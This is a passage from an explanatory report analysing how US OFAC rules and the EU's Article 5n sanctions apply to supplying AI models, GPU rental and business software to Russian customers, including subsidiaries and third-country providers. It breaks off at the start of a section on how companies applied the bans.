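On the day it signed the determination, OFAC issued *General License No. 25D*, a standing permission for telecommunications and internet communications with Russia. The licence covers services "incident to the exchange of communications over the internet", and its examples include email, social media, video conferencing, automated translation and web hosting. OFAC replaced 25D with 25E on 4 September 2024, before the IT ban took effect, according to its notice in the Federal Register.

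OFAC's later *General License No. 25G*, dated 30 October 2024, keeps the same core permission but excludes thirteen Russian broadcasters and other named entities, up from seven. OFAC's *Are transactions related to telecommunications and certain internet-based communications* (2022) explains that blocked companies not on the list can benefit from the permission.

Whether the general licence permits a service depends on what the service is for. An American host may rent a Russian newspaper the server that runs its website, because publishing a website is communication over the internet. A GPU cluster training an AI model does not obviously exchange communications with anyone, so if OFAC banned renting one out, the general licence would probably not permit it. A separate general licence, 6D, covers certain agricultural and medical transactions, including software updates for medical devices.

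The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the legal basis for the order, exempts the import and export of what OFAC summarises as "information or informational materials, regardless of format or medium". OFAC's *Publication of New Frequently Asked Question (FAQ) on Basic Information* (2024) adds that Americans need no authorisation for exempt activities. Because Congress put the exemption in the statute, OFAC cannot remove it with a determination.

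A finished film is clearly informational material. OFAC evidently doesn't see running software for a client that way, because it bans SaaS for covered software under the same statute. Renting out a processor looks more like SaaS than like exporting a film. The weights of a trained AI model are harder to classify, and OFAC's guidance on the determination does not discuss them.

### Would the ban cover a rented GPU server?

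Suppose the pump maker rents eight GPUs from an American provider that supplies only a login. The first part of the ban, on consultancy and design, does not apply because the provider gives no advice and writes no code. It would apply if the provider's engineers recommended how many GPUs to rent, connected them to the firm's systems or installed the firm's software. OFAC counts systems integration, installing applications and advice on hardware requirements as consultancy or design, whatever the customer plans to run.

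The second part of the ban applies only to services "for" the twelve listed types of software. OFAC says that cloud-based services "include" the delivery of software online, so the term could cover other services, but they too must be for a listed type. This part therefore doesn't cover a server for training a language model, or a hosted AI chatbot, which is software delivered online but not a listed type. An AI assistant built into a customer database could be covered, because customer relationship management software is listed.

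OFAC's definitions come closest to covering hardware rental in a clause on support services. The clause mentions "standby computer equipment and duplicate software in a separate location", which let a client's staff resume work after a fire or flood. Ordinary GPU rental has a different purpose, and the clause applies only to support for covered software.

The ban is harder to apply when a customer rents a server to run CAD software. If the provider offers servers with a CAD program already installed, the ban applies because the provider is delivering covered software. If the pump maker installs its own copy, the provider has arguably supplied only a machine, but the rental could also count as a cloud service "for" CAD. Under the determination, the answer does not depend on what the provider knows, and OFAC's published examples do not include rented servers. A cautious provider would refuse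 a customer who said it planned to install CAD software.

On 28 May 2024, two weeks before the Russian ban, OFAC updated its guidance on Cuba, *What types of internet-based services are authorized under general license*. That guidance uses "cloud-based services" more broadly, to include remote data storage, virtual machines and infrastructure as a service (IaaS). OFAC therefore already had terms for rented computing when it wrote the Russian ban, so leaving them out looks deliberate.

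That inference has limits because the Cuban guidance describes what Americans may supply under a broad embargo, and only where it supports communication over the internet. A long list of permitted services does not tell us how far the Russian determination's ban extends. Lawyers do compare such definitions across sanctions programmes, however, and TURBOFAC (2024) considers the Cuban list significant for Iran, where the rules permit certain cloud-based services without describing them. Even if OFAC applied the Cuban definition to Russia, the ban would cover virtual machines and servers only if they were used for the twelve types of software.

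Cloud companies have sometimes been unsure whether sanctions cover rented servers. In i2Coalition's *OFAC Letter On Request for Interpretive Guidance*, written after July 2015, a trade association of hosting and cloud companies asked OFAC to confirm that infrastructure as a service (IaaS) fell outside the Cuban embargo, or to license it if not. The association made the industry's usual argument that providers cannot see what customers run, but conceded that they can "readily determine" through standard screening whether a customer is in Cuba. That concession weakens the argument as a defence against a ban like the Russian one, which depends mainly on where the customer is.

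The 2022 quantum computing ban could cover renting a GPU server in one unusual case. Researchers simulate quantum computers on ordinary processors, so if a Moscow laboratory rented American GPUs to do this, the rental might count as infrastructure "related to" quantum computing.

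## When did the EU ban reach AI models and rented GPUs?

Since 25 November 2025, the EU has banned the supply of AI models and rented GPUs to Russian companies and the Russian government. The ban covers hosted chatbots, platforms on which customers train or run their own models, and access to GPUs, supercomputers and quantum computers. It sets no minimum size, so it applies to a single GPU rented for an hour as well as to a cluster of thousands. It is the closest precedent for controlling remote access to AI chips.

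### The October 2025 amendment

The Council of the European Union adopted the 19th sanctions package on 23 October 2025. Its *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2025) rewrote all of Article 5n and added banned services to the first paragraph. Article 5n(1)(g), the AI ban, covers "artificial intelligence services consisting of access to models or to platforms" for training, fine-tuning and inference. Training builds a model from data, fine-tuning adapts an existing model, and inference runs a model to get an output. Article 5n(1)(h), the computing ban, covers high-performance computing and quantum computing services, and expressly includes access to GPUs.

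The regulation's preamble gives the same reason for both, that these services help to enhance "Russia's technological capabilities". The European Commission's *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia* (2025) describes the aim as blocking Russian access to "advanced digital capabilities within the Union". Neither text limits the aim to military uses, so the ban would still apply to the Moscow pump maker even if it proved that its pumps go only to waterworks.

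The timetable was tighter than for earlier IT bans. The bans on IT consultancy and business software applied to new contracts immediately and gave suppliers about three months to end existing ones. The AI and computing bans gave everyone one month, until 25 November, and then applied to all contracts, old and new, so a Russian company halfway through training a model on European GPUs had no right to finish.

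The Commission published its guidance on the two bans on 22 January 2026, 58 days after they took effect. Squire Patton Boggs's *EU Sanctions Update* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes the guidance as expanding the scope of the banned services, but only the Council can do that. So a provider that had read the article too narrowly in December may already have been in breach.

### Hosted models

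In *Provision of Services*, the Commission says the AI ban covers the key services that let customers use and develop AI. One is access to a model that the provider hosts. The customer sends the model a question or some data and gets back an output, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The customer manages neither the model nor the machine it runs on.

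The Commission's examples are large language models, image and video generators, and specialised models for translation, transcription and writing code. The ban doesn't depend on a model's size or abilities, so it covers cheap office tools as well as the most advanced models. A European provider is not allowed to let the pump maker use a chatbot to draft letters or a speech model to transcribe its meetings.

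The ban probably covers free accounts too. The article bans anyone from "providing" the service and does not mention payment. The Commission also treats unpaid legal advice the same as paid advice under it.

AI features inside other products are harder to classify. An ordinary word processor is outside the software ban, as the section on 2022 to 2024 explained. But if it has a writing assistant that calls a hosted language model, the vendor is also giving its Russian customer access to a model. The guidance doesn't cover this case. A cautious vendor could keep selling the word processor to Russian companies but turn off the assistant.

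Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. The pump maker can probably download such a model without the developer breaching the AI ban. In all the Commission's examples of access, a provider hosts the model or supplies the infrastructure to run it. The software ban also uses the verbs "sell, supply, transfer, export", while the AI ban uses only "provide". And a separate ban in Article 5n on licensing intellectual property covers the listed business software but not AI models. However, "access to models" is loose enough for someone to argue that the AI ban does cover downloads.

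### Platforms for a customer's own model

The AI ban also covers computing infrastructure and software tools that let customers work on models of their own. The Commission gives examples for each stage:

- training a new model on the provider's GPUs or TPUs, which are Google's AI chips
- uploading data to adapt an existing model
- uploading a finished model and running it on the provider's machines

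The example of running a finished model could apply very broadly. A small model can run on an ordinary server, and almost any rented server lets the customer upload one. If that made a server an AI platform, the ban would cover most web hosting. This seems unlikely, because the Commission says cloud services are generally outside the ban on IT consultancy. A more sensible reading limits the ban to services that a provider sets up or sells for AI work. But neither the article nor the guidance states that limit, so a host that knows a Russian company is running a model on its ordinary server has some reason to worry.

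*Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2033* (2025), a summary of the adopted law by Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, says EU companies may no longer offer Russia "artificial intelligence" services. The law's article is narrower and covers only access to models and platforms. Labelling pictures for a training set, for example, doesn't obviously give the customer access to either.

### GPUs, supercomputers and quantum computers

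The Commission says the computing ban is meant to stop the Russian government and Russian companies from using "EU large-scale computational power" for highly complex tasks. It names training large AI models, scientific and engineering simulations, financial modelling, risk analysis and detailed rendering for industrial design. A European provider is barred from renting the pump maker a GPU to simulate water flowing through a valve, even if the simulation involves no AI.

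The ban also covers TPUs and "comparable accelerators", so the Council does not have to amend the law whenever a manufacturer brings out a new type of AI chip. The Commission lists several ways of selling access:

- GPU-powered virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical one
- "bare metal" servers, where the customer gets a whole physical machine
- access to GPU or other high-performance clusters through an API
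- time on a supercomputer

The list expressly includes virtual machines and servers rented through compute marketplaces, which connect people who have spare GPUs with people who want to rent them. A marketplace that owns no machines must still comply, because Article 5n also prohibits brokering and other services related to the banned ones. GPU owners must comply too, including individuals in the EU, so a student in Lisbon may not rent the graphics card in a gaming computer to the pump maker. The student may have no practical way of knowing who the renter is unless the marketplace checks.

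Quantum computing services include access to quantum computers and to "quantum-emulating software", which imitates a quantum computer on ordinary chips. It is somewhat unclear whether the American quantum ban stops a Moscow laboratory from renting GPUs to run such software. Under EU law, the laboratory can't rent the GPUs or use the provider's emulator. The EU wording also appears to cover a simple online emulator for teaching, even if an ordinary laptop could do the same calculations.

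High-performance computing does not always involve GPUs. Many supercomputers have run on ordinary processors, and a company can link ordinary servers to work on one problem. One GPU is enough to trigger the ban, but the guidance doesn't specify how many ordinary servers count as high-performance computing. The lack of a threshold therefore creates more uncertainty for hosts without GPUs than for hosts with them.

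The table applies the two bans to things the pump maker might want. The answers marked "probably" or "unclear" go beyond the examples in the guidance.

| What the company wants | AI ban | Computing ban |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot | Banned | Probably outside |
| Platform for fine-tuning a model on GPUs | Banned | Banned |
| GPU virtual machine for a pump simulation | Outside | Banned |
| Time on a supercomputer for a pump simulation | Outside | Banned |
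| Online quantum emulator | Outside | Banned |
| Ordinary server for a website | Outside | Outside |
| Ordinary server for a small AI model | Unclear | Outside |
| A hundred linked ordinary servers for a simulation | Outside | Unclear |
| Published model to download | Probably outside | Outside |
| Space in a data centre for GPUs it already owns | Unclear | Probably outside |

### One GPU for an hour, or thousands for months

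Article 5n sets no minimum number of chips, chip speed or amount of computation. The definitions that the 19th package added to the regulation don't set one either, and the guidance doesn't suggest one.

In a hypothetical comparison, the pump maker rents one GPU for an hour, and a Russian AI company rents 10,000 for 90 days, a total of 21.6 million GPU-hours. If each GPU sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the pump maker's GPU performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations and the AI company's GPUs perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵.

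Article 5n treats the AI company's and the pump maker's rentals the same way, although the AI company's total is large enough to train a very capable model. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The pump maker would have to rent its GPU for almost 800 years to reach that threshold.

The article expressly includes access to GPU computing without mentioning an amount, and the Commission reads those words as covering "GPU-as-a-Service" in general, so even the pump maker's hour probably counts. A provider could argue that an hour is too small, because the Commission describes the purpose as blocking "large-scale" computing and the article mentions GPUs as an example of high-performance computing, which ordinarily suggests more than one card. But it would be unwise to rely on the purpose when the wording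 is so plain.

A threshold's effect would depend on what it measured. A minimum chip speed would exempt the Lisbon student's old graphics card, but it would apply equally to an hour's use of a fast chip and to three months' use.

A threshold based on the number of chips in use at once would separate the two customers. A limit of 100 would allow the pump maker's simulation but block the AI company from renting its cluster. With 99 chips, the AI company's work would take about 25 years. The company could rent small groups of chips from many providers at the same time, but these would be a poor substitute for one cluster because training a large model usually requires fast connections between the chips.

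A threshold based on total operations would better reflect what matters for training, but it would be easier to avoid. The AI company could rent 10,000 GPUs from one provider for nine days, save its partly trained model, and move to the next provider. It could complete the training run after ten providers, each of which would have supplied only about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the AI Act's figure. Providers or governments would have to share records to detect this.

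Without a threshold, a GPU provider only has to work out whether the ban covers the customer, and doesn't have to measure anything. This suits a sanction meant to weaken Russian technology as a whole, since the Council has no particular reason to spare the pump maker. A control aimed only at the largest AI models would probably need a threshold, despite the extra work of measurement, because regulators would have much less reason to stop small simulations.

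### What the Council left undefined

The 19th package defines crypto-assets by referring to the EU's law on them, and defines tourism services with a list. It doesn't define an AI model, a platform or high-performance computing. The Council could have used the AI Act's existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model.

Borrowing them might have narrowed the ban. For example, the Commission includes models that only transcribe speech, which aren't general-purpose models. The broader wording also makes it harder for providers to avoid the ban by redesigning a product. But a company with an ordinary forecasting tool, which may contain a small statistical model, can't look up whether the EU considers that tool AI under Article 5n.

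The Commission could have reduced this uncertainty by giving examples of what remains legal, as it did for the ban on satellite services in the same package. *Provision of Services* confirms that the satellite ban does not affect ordinary GPS signals, drone photographs or weather information that governments make public. But its answers on AI and computing list only services that the bans cover.

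### Exceptions and open-source projects

National authorities can authorise AI and computing services for the same general purposes as IT consultancy. For example, if the Munich manufacturer gives all its factories access to an AI assistant, it needs an authorisation to include its Moscow plant. The 19th package also let authorities allow services to continue until 31 December 2026 if this was strictly necessary for a company to leave Russia or close its business there.

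One of the general purposes, which mentions "data centre services in the Union", is about communication services that EU telecommunications operators provide. It lets an authority approve the communications a data centre needs, but doesn't clearly let it approve the rental of the data centre's GPUs.

The AI and computing bans have no automatic exemption for emergencies, unlike the bans on software and satellite services. If a Russian dam operator faced a dangerous flood, a European company could send it the satellite images it needed without an authorisation, but a provider would need one before renting it GPUs to analyse those images. The provider could apply, for instance, on the ground that the GPUs are necessary to keep critical safety infrastructure running. The authorisation may come too late if the analysis has to start within hours.

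The package added an exception for work on open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect, change and share. Under Article 5n(9b), authorities may let a provider supply AI services, computing or listed business software if they are "strictly necessary for the contribution of Russian nationals to international open-source projects". Because this is a derogation, the provider must apply first.

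The reference to Russian nationals is slightly odd, because Article 5n does not stop anyone from serving private individuals. A hobbyist in Kazan who uses a European coding model at home to improve an open-source program doesn't need the derogation. It seems more useful to a programmer who contributes through an employer or university in Russia, since the service might then benefit an organisation that the ban covers.

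Suppose a programmer at a Russian software company wants to fix an international open-source library that runs on GPUs, and needs to test the change on several kinds of GPU that the company doesn't have. A European cloud provider could ask its national authority to approve a rental for those tests. If the authority interprets "strictly necessary" the way the Commission interprets "strictly" elsewhere in the article, the provider would have to explain why the programmer couldn't test the code another way. The approval would not cover the company's commercial work.

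The regulation doesn't define "international" or "open-source", or limit how others may use the resulting code. Once the project publishes the improved code, the Russian company can use it like anyone else. The derogation therefore allows Russia some benefit so that Russian programmers can stay involved in shared software. But applying to a government authority is a lot of work for someone who wants to correct a few lines of code, and the project or provider may decline the contribution.

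### Services to the Russian government

The 19th package also added Article 5n(4), the authorisation rule for all other services to the Russian government. According to the preamble, the aim is to check in advance whether a service might contribute to Russia's "military, technological or industrial capacity". Contracts from before the package could continue without authorisation until 1 January 2026.

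An authority must decide case by case whether the service fits the objectives of the EU's sanctions. It has more freedom to approve an ordinary server for a Russian ministry than a GPU, because the server doesn't have to be for one of the specific purposes in the derogations. It also has more freedom to refuse, because no one has to show that the server is on a list of dangerous technologies.

This rule makes the unclear boundaries less important when the customer is the Russian government. If a ministry wants to rent a hundred ordinary servers, a provider may not know whether they count as high-performance computing, but it still can't supply them without permission.

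Article 5ah, a separate part of the package, has a similar effect on companies based in listed special economic zones, where Russia offers tax and other advantages. It bans new contracts with them for any goods or services. For two zones, Alabuga and Technopolis Moscow, it also required EU companies to end existing contracts within three months. If the pump maker had its registered office in Technopolis Moscow, a European host could not rent it even a plain web server without an exception. The ban also covers companies elsewhere that a company in a listed zone owns or controls, so a host may need to know who owns its customer as well as where the customer is.

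### Changes up to December 2026

Belarus has its own EU sanctions regulation, 765/2006, so a ban in Article 5n does not automatically apply to customers there. *Client alert EU sanctions 19th* (2025) records that the 19th package came with Regulation 2025/2041, which amends the Belarus rules. In its announcement, the European Commission says the package copied "certain" trade, financial and services provisions into those rules, but doesn't say whether they covered AI or GPU rental. A provider with customers in Belarus therefore has to check the Belarus regulation itself.

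In the 20th package, the Council of the European Union (2026) added managed security services to Article 5n(1), effective 25 May 2026. These are cybersecurity services that a company buys from an outside provider, such as help responding to an attack. The Council took the definition from the EU's Cybersecurity Act, so companies have a reference point that they lack for the AI and computing bans. A host that rents the pump maker an ordinary server may now have to leave out monitoring for intruders.

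The 20th package also relaxed the authorisation rule for Russian embassies and consulates in the EU. Suppliers no longer need approval for services that are strictly necessary for an embassy to function, such as public utilities, unless Article 5n bans them. The AI and computing bans still apply to embassies. A special derogation lets an authority approve legal advice, engineering or IT consultancy for them, but it doesn't include AI models or GPUs.

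In the same package, the EU banned European universities, research institutes and companies that do research from accepting Russian public money. According to the preamble, joint research can give Russian organisations "access to infrastructure", as well as knowledge and training. A university supercomputer is one example. The funding ban could remove a reason for a university to give a Russian partner computing time, although the computing ban already prohibits this.

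The 20th package did not change the wording of the AI or computing bans, and neither the 21st package nor the proposed 22nd appears to add restrictions on digital services. Some news outlets had already used the name "22nd package" for an October decision that added people and companies to the sanctions lists, so articles using that name may mean either that decision or the proposed package.

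## Whom do the bans reach when the customer or provider is in a third country?

The EU and US bans apply only to providers with a European or American connection. A Kazakh cloud company without one can legally serve the Moscow pump maker. European and American vendors can't serve the pump maker itself, but they can serve its subsidiary in Kazakhstan as long as the benefit doesn't go to Russia. A vendor may find it hard to tell whether the subsidiary is using a service itself or passing it on to Moscow.

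### Which providers have to comply

Article 13 of Regulation 833/2014 defines who has to comply with the EU bans:

- anyone in the EU
- EU nationals, wherever they are
- companies formed under the law of a member state, wherever they operate
- any other company, for business it does at least partly in the EU

The last item could matter a great deal for cloud companies. An Emirati company that rents out GPUs in a Frankfurt data centre is probably doing part of its business in the EU and would have to refuse the pump maker. It probably wouldn't have to refuse if it offered the pump maker GPUs in Abu Dhabi instead. The European Commission's guidance on Article 5n doesn't discuss such a case.

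The bans apply to European companies even if they are Russian-owned. *Provision of Services* confirms that an EU subsidiary may not supply banned services or software to its parent in Russia, so the pump maker can't get its CAD program through a subsidiary in Hamburg.

The bans also apply to EU nationals who work for non-EU companies, so a Polish engineer at the Emirati cloud company may not set up GPUs in Abu Dhabi for the pump maker, although the cloud company may rent it the GPUs.

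The American ban, set out in OFAC's determination, applies to US persons everywhere and to services that anyone supplies "from the United States". The location of a foreign provider's servers can therefore matter. For example, an Emirati company that delivers CAD subscriptions from servers in Virginia is arguably supplying them from the United States.

### Foreign subsidiaries of European and American companies

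Suppose a German cloud company has a subsidiary in Dubai that rents GPUs to the pump maker. The subsidiary is an Emirati company, and McCann FitzGerald's *EU Sanctions against Russia and Belarus* points out that non-EU subsidiaries are not directly subject to EU law. But the German parent is, and it could be breaking either of two rules.

The bans also cover indirect provision, which means supplying a service through an intermediary for the benefit of a banned recipient. The Commission says in *Provision of Services* that supplying Russian companies through subsidiaries in third countries "could be considered" indirect provision. The case for applying the ban is strongest if a German company runs the GPUs and its Dubai subsidiary only signs the contract. It is much weaker if the subsidiary owns its GPUs, finds its own customers and needs nothing from Germany.

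In June 2024 the Council of the European Union added Article 8a to *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2024). The article requires Europeans to "undertake their best efforts" to stop foreign companies they own or control from undermining the sanctions. According to Mondaq, the preamble bases this duty on the parent's "decisive influence" but accepts that EU sanctions apply only within the limits of Article 13. The EU therefore regulates the parent's conduct without changing the subsidiary's own legal position.

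The Commission explained the best-efforts duty in November 2024 and again in August 2025. Best efforts means all "suitable and necessary" actions that are feasible for a company of that kind and size, according to K&L Gates' *Article 8a Best Efforts Explained* (2025). According to Baker McKenzie's *EU Commission Issues New Guidance on Best Efforts Obligations* (2025), the Commission considers this stricter than "reasonable efforts" and distinguishes undermining sanctions from breaching them. An EU exporter that sells banned goods to Russia breaches the sanctions. If its foreign subsidiary sells them, the sale undermines the sanctions, and the parent must use its best efforts to prevent it.

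The German company therefore can't simply let the Dubai rental continue. A parent that knows about such business and allows it can be liable, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *European Commission Releases FAQs on the “Best Effort” Obligation under EU Sanctions* (2024). Not knowing is a defence only if the parent can show that it made appropriate checks.

The duty under Article 8a covers every non-EU company that an EU parent owns or controls, including those in Russia, as Mayer Brown (2024) notes. But the Commission accepts that a parent may lose control for reasons it didn't cause, for example if the Russian state took over the management of its Moscow subsidiary. A European investor with a small, non-controlling stake in an Emirati cloud company has no duty under the article.

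A software vendor may find it harder than a GPU provider to avoid responsibility for a subsidiary's sales. Mondaq's *Extraterritorial Application of EU Sanctions Targeting Russia* warns that a parent may breach Article 8a if it doesn't stop foreign subsidiaries from using its intellectual property to supply goods covered by an EU export ban. The warning concerns goods, but a Dubai subsidiary that sells its German parent's CAD program in Russia would seem to raise the same problem, because the parent could end the sales by withdrawing the licence.

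OFAC's determination has no equivalent of Article 8a, which requires a European parent to try to stop a foreign subsidiary's banned sale. An American parent may not approve, finance or otherwise assist such a sale, but if a Dubai subsidiary makes it entirely by itself, the parent doesn't have to intervene.

### Providers with no European or American connection

An unconnected Chinese, Emirati or Kazakh cloud company does not have to comply with the bans, but it is less useful to the pump maker if it needs continuing help from someone who does.

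A Kazakh reseller of a German CAD program depends on the German vendor to run it. If the vendor knows that the reseller's customer is in Moscow, it is indirectly supplying a banned recipient, and it can close the account. The same applies to a Kazakh company that resells time on a German provider's GPUs. But a Kazakh company that owns its GPUs can keep renting them out, because no European provider runs the service or can cut off its customers. Export controls may have applied when the company bought the chips, and may still apply if it resells them.

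The EU and the US can still pressure foreign companies that don't have to comply with their bans. In its 19th package, the EU added 45 entities to its list of those supporting Russia's military-industrial complex, including some third-country entities that help Russia get around restrictions, according to the Sanctions Monitoring Board's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2033 of 23 October 2025*. European exporters face tighter limits on what they may sell to listed entities. The Board mentions microelectronics, drones and machine tools, but not cloud services.

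The US can also put pressure on banks. Under OFAC guidance from June 2024, a foreign bank risks sanctions if it handles a significant transaction involving Russia's "military-industrial base". OFAC defines that base to include anyone operating in Russia's technology or manufacturing sectors, among others. A Kazakh cloud company may therefore be free to rent GPUs to the pump maker and still struggle to find a bank that will take the payment.

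### Which customers the bans cover

The EU bans cover the Russian government and entities "established in Russia". Where a company is established depends on where it was incorporated, not on who owns it or where it pays tax. In *Provision of Services*, the Commission says that the bans cover a Russian company's foreign branches because a branch has no legal personality of its own. European providers may serve a foreign subsidiary, which is a separate legal entity, unless the service is for the benefit of the Russian parent.

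The pump maker's Dubai office can therefore be legal or illegal for a European provider to serve depending on whether it is a branch or a subsidiary, even if the same ten people would work there either way.

The EU bans may treat a foreign company's Russian subsidiary differently from its Russian branch. A Chinese manufacturer's Moscow subsidiary is a Russian company, so the bans cover it. If the manufacturer had only a branch in Moscow, the branch would presumably count as part of a Chinese company and fall outside the bans. The Commission has not addressed that case, so a cautious provider would refuse to serve the branch.

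The EU bans do not cover private individuals. Many self-employed Russians register as individual entrepreneurs, which doesn't create a separate legal person, so a European provider can apparently rent a GPU to a freelance engineer. But if an employee of the pump maker uses a personal account to run the company's simulations, the company benefits and this is indirect provision to it, though the provider may see only a private customer with a Russian address.

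OFAC's wording includes individuals in Russia, although its examples leave it unclear whether the ban covers them. The American ban depends on location, not nationality, so a Russian programmer who has moved to Almaty is outside it unless the work is for someone in Russia.

The table shows how these rules apply to a CAD subscription and to GPU rental, assuming that the provider must comply and that no exemption, exclusion or authorisation applies. It leaves out American GPU rental because OFAC's ban probably doesn't cover bare servers, whoever the customer is.

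| Customer | CAD subscription, EU | CAD subscription, US | GPU rental, EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow company | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Its Dubai branch | Banned | Probably banned | Banned |
| Its Kazakh subsidiary, working for itself | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The same subsidiary, passing access to the parent | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Private person in Moscow | Allowed | Unclear, but within the wording | Allowed |

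The US ban on IT services probably covers the Moscow company's Dubai branch, because a contract with the branch is a contract with the company, which is located in Russia. This is uncertain because OFAC's examples for the ban don't mention branches.

### What counts as a benefit to Russia

Whether the bans cover a service to the Kazakh subsidiary depends on who benefits from the service. OFAC treats a service as indirect if its benefit "is ultimately received" by a person located in Russia. The European Commission asks whether a service to a foreign subsidiary is "actually" for the benefit of the Russian parent.

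Neither authority can mean every kind of benefit. If CAD software makes the Kazakh subsidiary more efficient, its profits rise and its Russian parent benefits as the owner. If that counted, vendors could not serve any Russian-owned subsidiary, yet both authorities say they may. The question must therefore be who uses the service or the work done with it.

OFAC gives three examples of banned indirect supply:

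- An American company designs supply chain software for a foreign subsidiary, which is acting for its Russian parent and plans to pass the software on.
- An American company designs accounting software for a foreign reseller, which indicates that it will supply a Russian company.
- An American company provides enterprise software and support to a foreign subsidiary, and employees of the Russian parent phone the support line.

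These are the easy cases, because the American company can see from the order, the reseller's statement or the phone calls that the service is going to Russia. In OFAC's permitted examples, the subsidiary has an office, staff and business in its own country. In one of them, an American company provides cloud-based software for designing buildings, so a real Kazakh business may use such software even if its owner is in Moscow.

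The Commission's fullest example, which concerns legal advice, suggests sorting mixed cases by who mostly benefits. Advice to an EU subsidiary on leasing cars for local staff is unlikely to count as indirect provision, because it mostly benefits the subsidiary, but advice on a new global corporate structure probably does. By analogy, a CAD subscription for designing a pump station in Almaty would be acceptable, but an ERP system that plans production for the whole group would not.

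The Commission adds in the same answer that legal advice is indirect when someone other than the recipient is "(also)" benefiting. If that applied to software and computing, a European provider would have to refuse even when the Kazakh subsidiary did most of the work for its own benefit. OFAC's word "ultimately" may leave more room for a minor benefit to the parent, but OFAC has not set a percentage either.

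### Telling the subsidiary's own use from the parent's

To tell the two Kazakh cases apart, a provider would need to know who is using the account, what work they are doing and where the results go.

The provider can check some of this when the customer signs up by asking who owns the subsidiary, how many people it employs and what it makes. If a company with 20 engineers orders 200 CAD seats, the provider has good reason to ask who the other 180 are for. It can also require the customer to promise not to share access with anyone in Russia, but that won't stop a customer that is willing to break the promise.

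After that, the provider has to keep watching, because a subsidiary can start sharing access at any time. Logins from Moscow are a warning sign, but they don't prove a breach, since a Kazakh engineer may be visiting the head office. The absence of such logins is even weaker evidence of compliance, because Moscow staff can use a VPN or work through a computer in Almaty, and the provider then sees only a Kazakh network address.

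A CAD vendor may have more evidence, because it runs the program and may store the drawings. If most of the drawings carried the name of a Moscow factory, that would be a strong hint. But looking at them raises problems, since customers expect a vendor to keep their drawings confidential.

GPU rental is harder to check because the parent may not need access. Suppose engineers at the subsidiary in Almaty rent 64 GPUs, train a model to find defects in pump castings, and email the finished model to Moscow. Every login comes from the subsidiary's staff. If they did the work for the parent, the rental still looks like indirect provision, but to detect this the provider would need to know who ordered the model and who received it. Its records of processor time show neither, and the provider can't track the model after the customer downloads it.

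The EU and US rules also treat mistakes differently. Article 12 of the EU regulation bans knowingly and intentionally taking part in circumvention, and a separate clause protects European providers that made proper checks and had no reason to suspect a breach. OFAC's determination doesn't depend on what the provider knew.

### Software contracts with multinational companies

The European Commission has relaxed the test for multinational customers. Under its February 2024 guidance on software, EU vendors may continue to supply clients with many subsidiaries and affiliates around the world, "including when some of those affiliates are Russian". Vendors must take more care if the client may want the software for "predominant use" in Russia. They must also check that they are not taking part in circumvention.

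For example, a German vendor might sell an Indian engineering group 10,000 CAD seats, including 150 for its Russian subsidiary. The allowance appears to cover this sale. It would not cover a sale of 200 seats with 150 for Russia, because the group would be buying the software mostly for its Russian business. The Commission doesn't say whether "predominant" means more than half, or whether to count seats, hours of use or something else.

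The allowance is hard to reconcile with the ban on supplying entities established in Russia, since the 150 users in the first example get the same software that a Russian company couldn't buy for itself. It also dates from when companies could still supply Western-owned Russian subsidiaries without authorisation. The Munich manufacturer now needs an authorisation to give its Moscow plant access to the group's ERP system, even if the vendor can rely on the allowance when it sells to Munich. The Indian group isn't subject to EU law, so it doesn't need an authorisation.

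The current edition of *Provision of Services* still refers readers to the software guidance, but its answers on AI and GPUs contain no similar allowance. A European provider shouldn't assume it can rent a global GPU cluster to the Indian group and let the Russian subsidiary use a small part of it.

### What a headquarters test would change

A headquarters test covers a company wherever it operates if its parent is based in the target country. The US already uses one in its chip export controls for companies headquartered in China and other countries under arms embargoes, and a government could apply the same kind of test to Russia.

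Such a test would cover the Moscow company, its Dubai branch and its Kazakh subsidiary. The provider would need to know who owned the customer, but it wouldn't have to work out what the customer was doing in each job, so the castings model would no longer be a problem.

The test would also cover harmless business. Even if the Kazakh subsidiary employed only Kazakhs and designed pumps for Kazakh waterworks, it would lose its software because its owner is in Moscow. The test might suit a government that wants to weaken Russian companies everywhere, but it fits less well with the EU's stated aim of limiting Russia's own technological capabilities. Kazakhstan might also reasonably object.

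A test based only on headquarters also misses some customers that the current bans cover. It would allow European companies to serve a Chinese group's Moscow factory, because the group has its headquarters in China. The current EU ban prohibits this because the factory is a Russian company. The headquarters test would also miss an independent Kazakh reseller with no Russian shareholders, even if all its customers were in Moscow. The benefit test covers that reseller in principle, although the provider still has to find out who the final customer is.

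Companies can change their ownership to escape a headquarters test. The pump maker's owners could put a Dubai holding company at the top of the group, or sell the Kazakh subsidiary to a friendly local manager. A regulator would have to decide whether "headquarters" means the place of incorporation, the home of the largest shareholders or the place where directors make decisions. The benefit test is harder to escape this way because a new shareholder doesn't change where the service goes.

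The EU uses ownership tests elsewhere. The regulation that introduced Article 8a also restricts road transport in the EU by companies with at least 25% Russian ownership, and requires them to disclose their ownership to national authorities, according to the Sanctions Monitoring Board's *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1745 of 24 June 2024*. Stakes held by Russians who are also EU nationals or have an EU residence permit don't count toward the 25%. Article 5n gives cloud providers no comparable disclosure, so they would have to investigate ownership themselves.

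The two tests may differ less in practice than in wording. A provider that can't tell what a Russian-owned subsidiary is doing may refuse all such customers, and then the Kazakh waterworks engineers lose their software anyway. A government could reduce this uncertainty by applying the ban to Russian-owned subsidiaries unless they show that the work is their own. The subsidiary would then have to produce its contracts and staff lists, which the provider doesn't have, but someone would still have to check that they were genuine.

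## How have cloud and software companies applied the bans?

The largest American cloud companies stopped taking new Russian customers in March 2022, long before any ban covered their ordinary products. When the bans came, companies applied them unevenly. Microsoft kept serving some Russian companies for about eight weeks after the deadline given in its own letter, while several smaller software companies cut off people they could legally have kept serving. Neither OFAC nor any European authority appears to have published a penalty for breaching the IT bans.

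### The withdrawals of 2022

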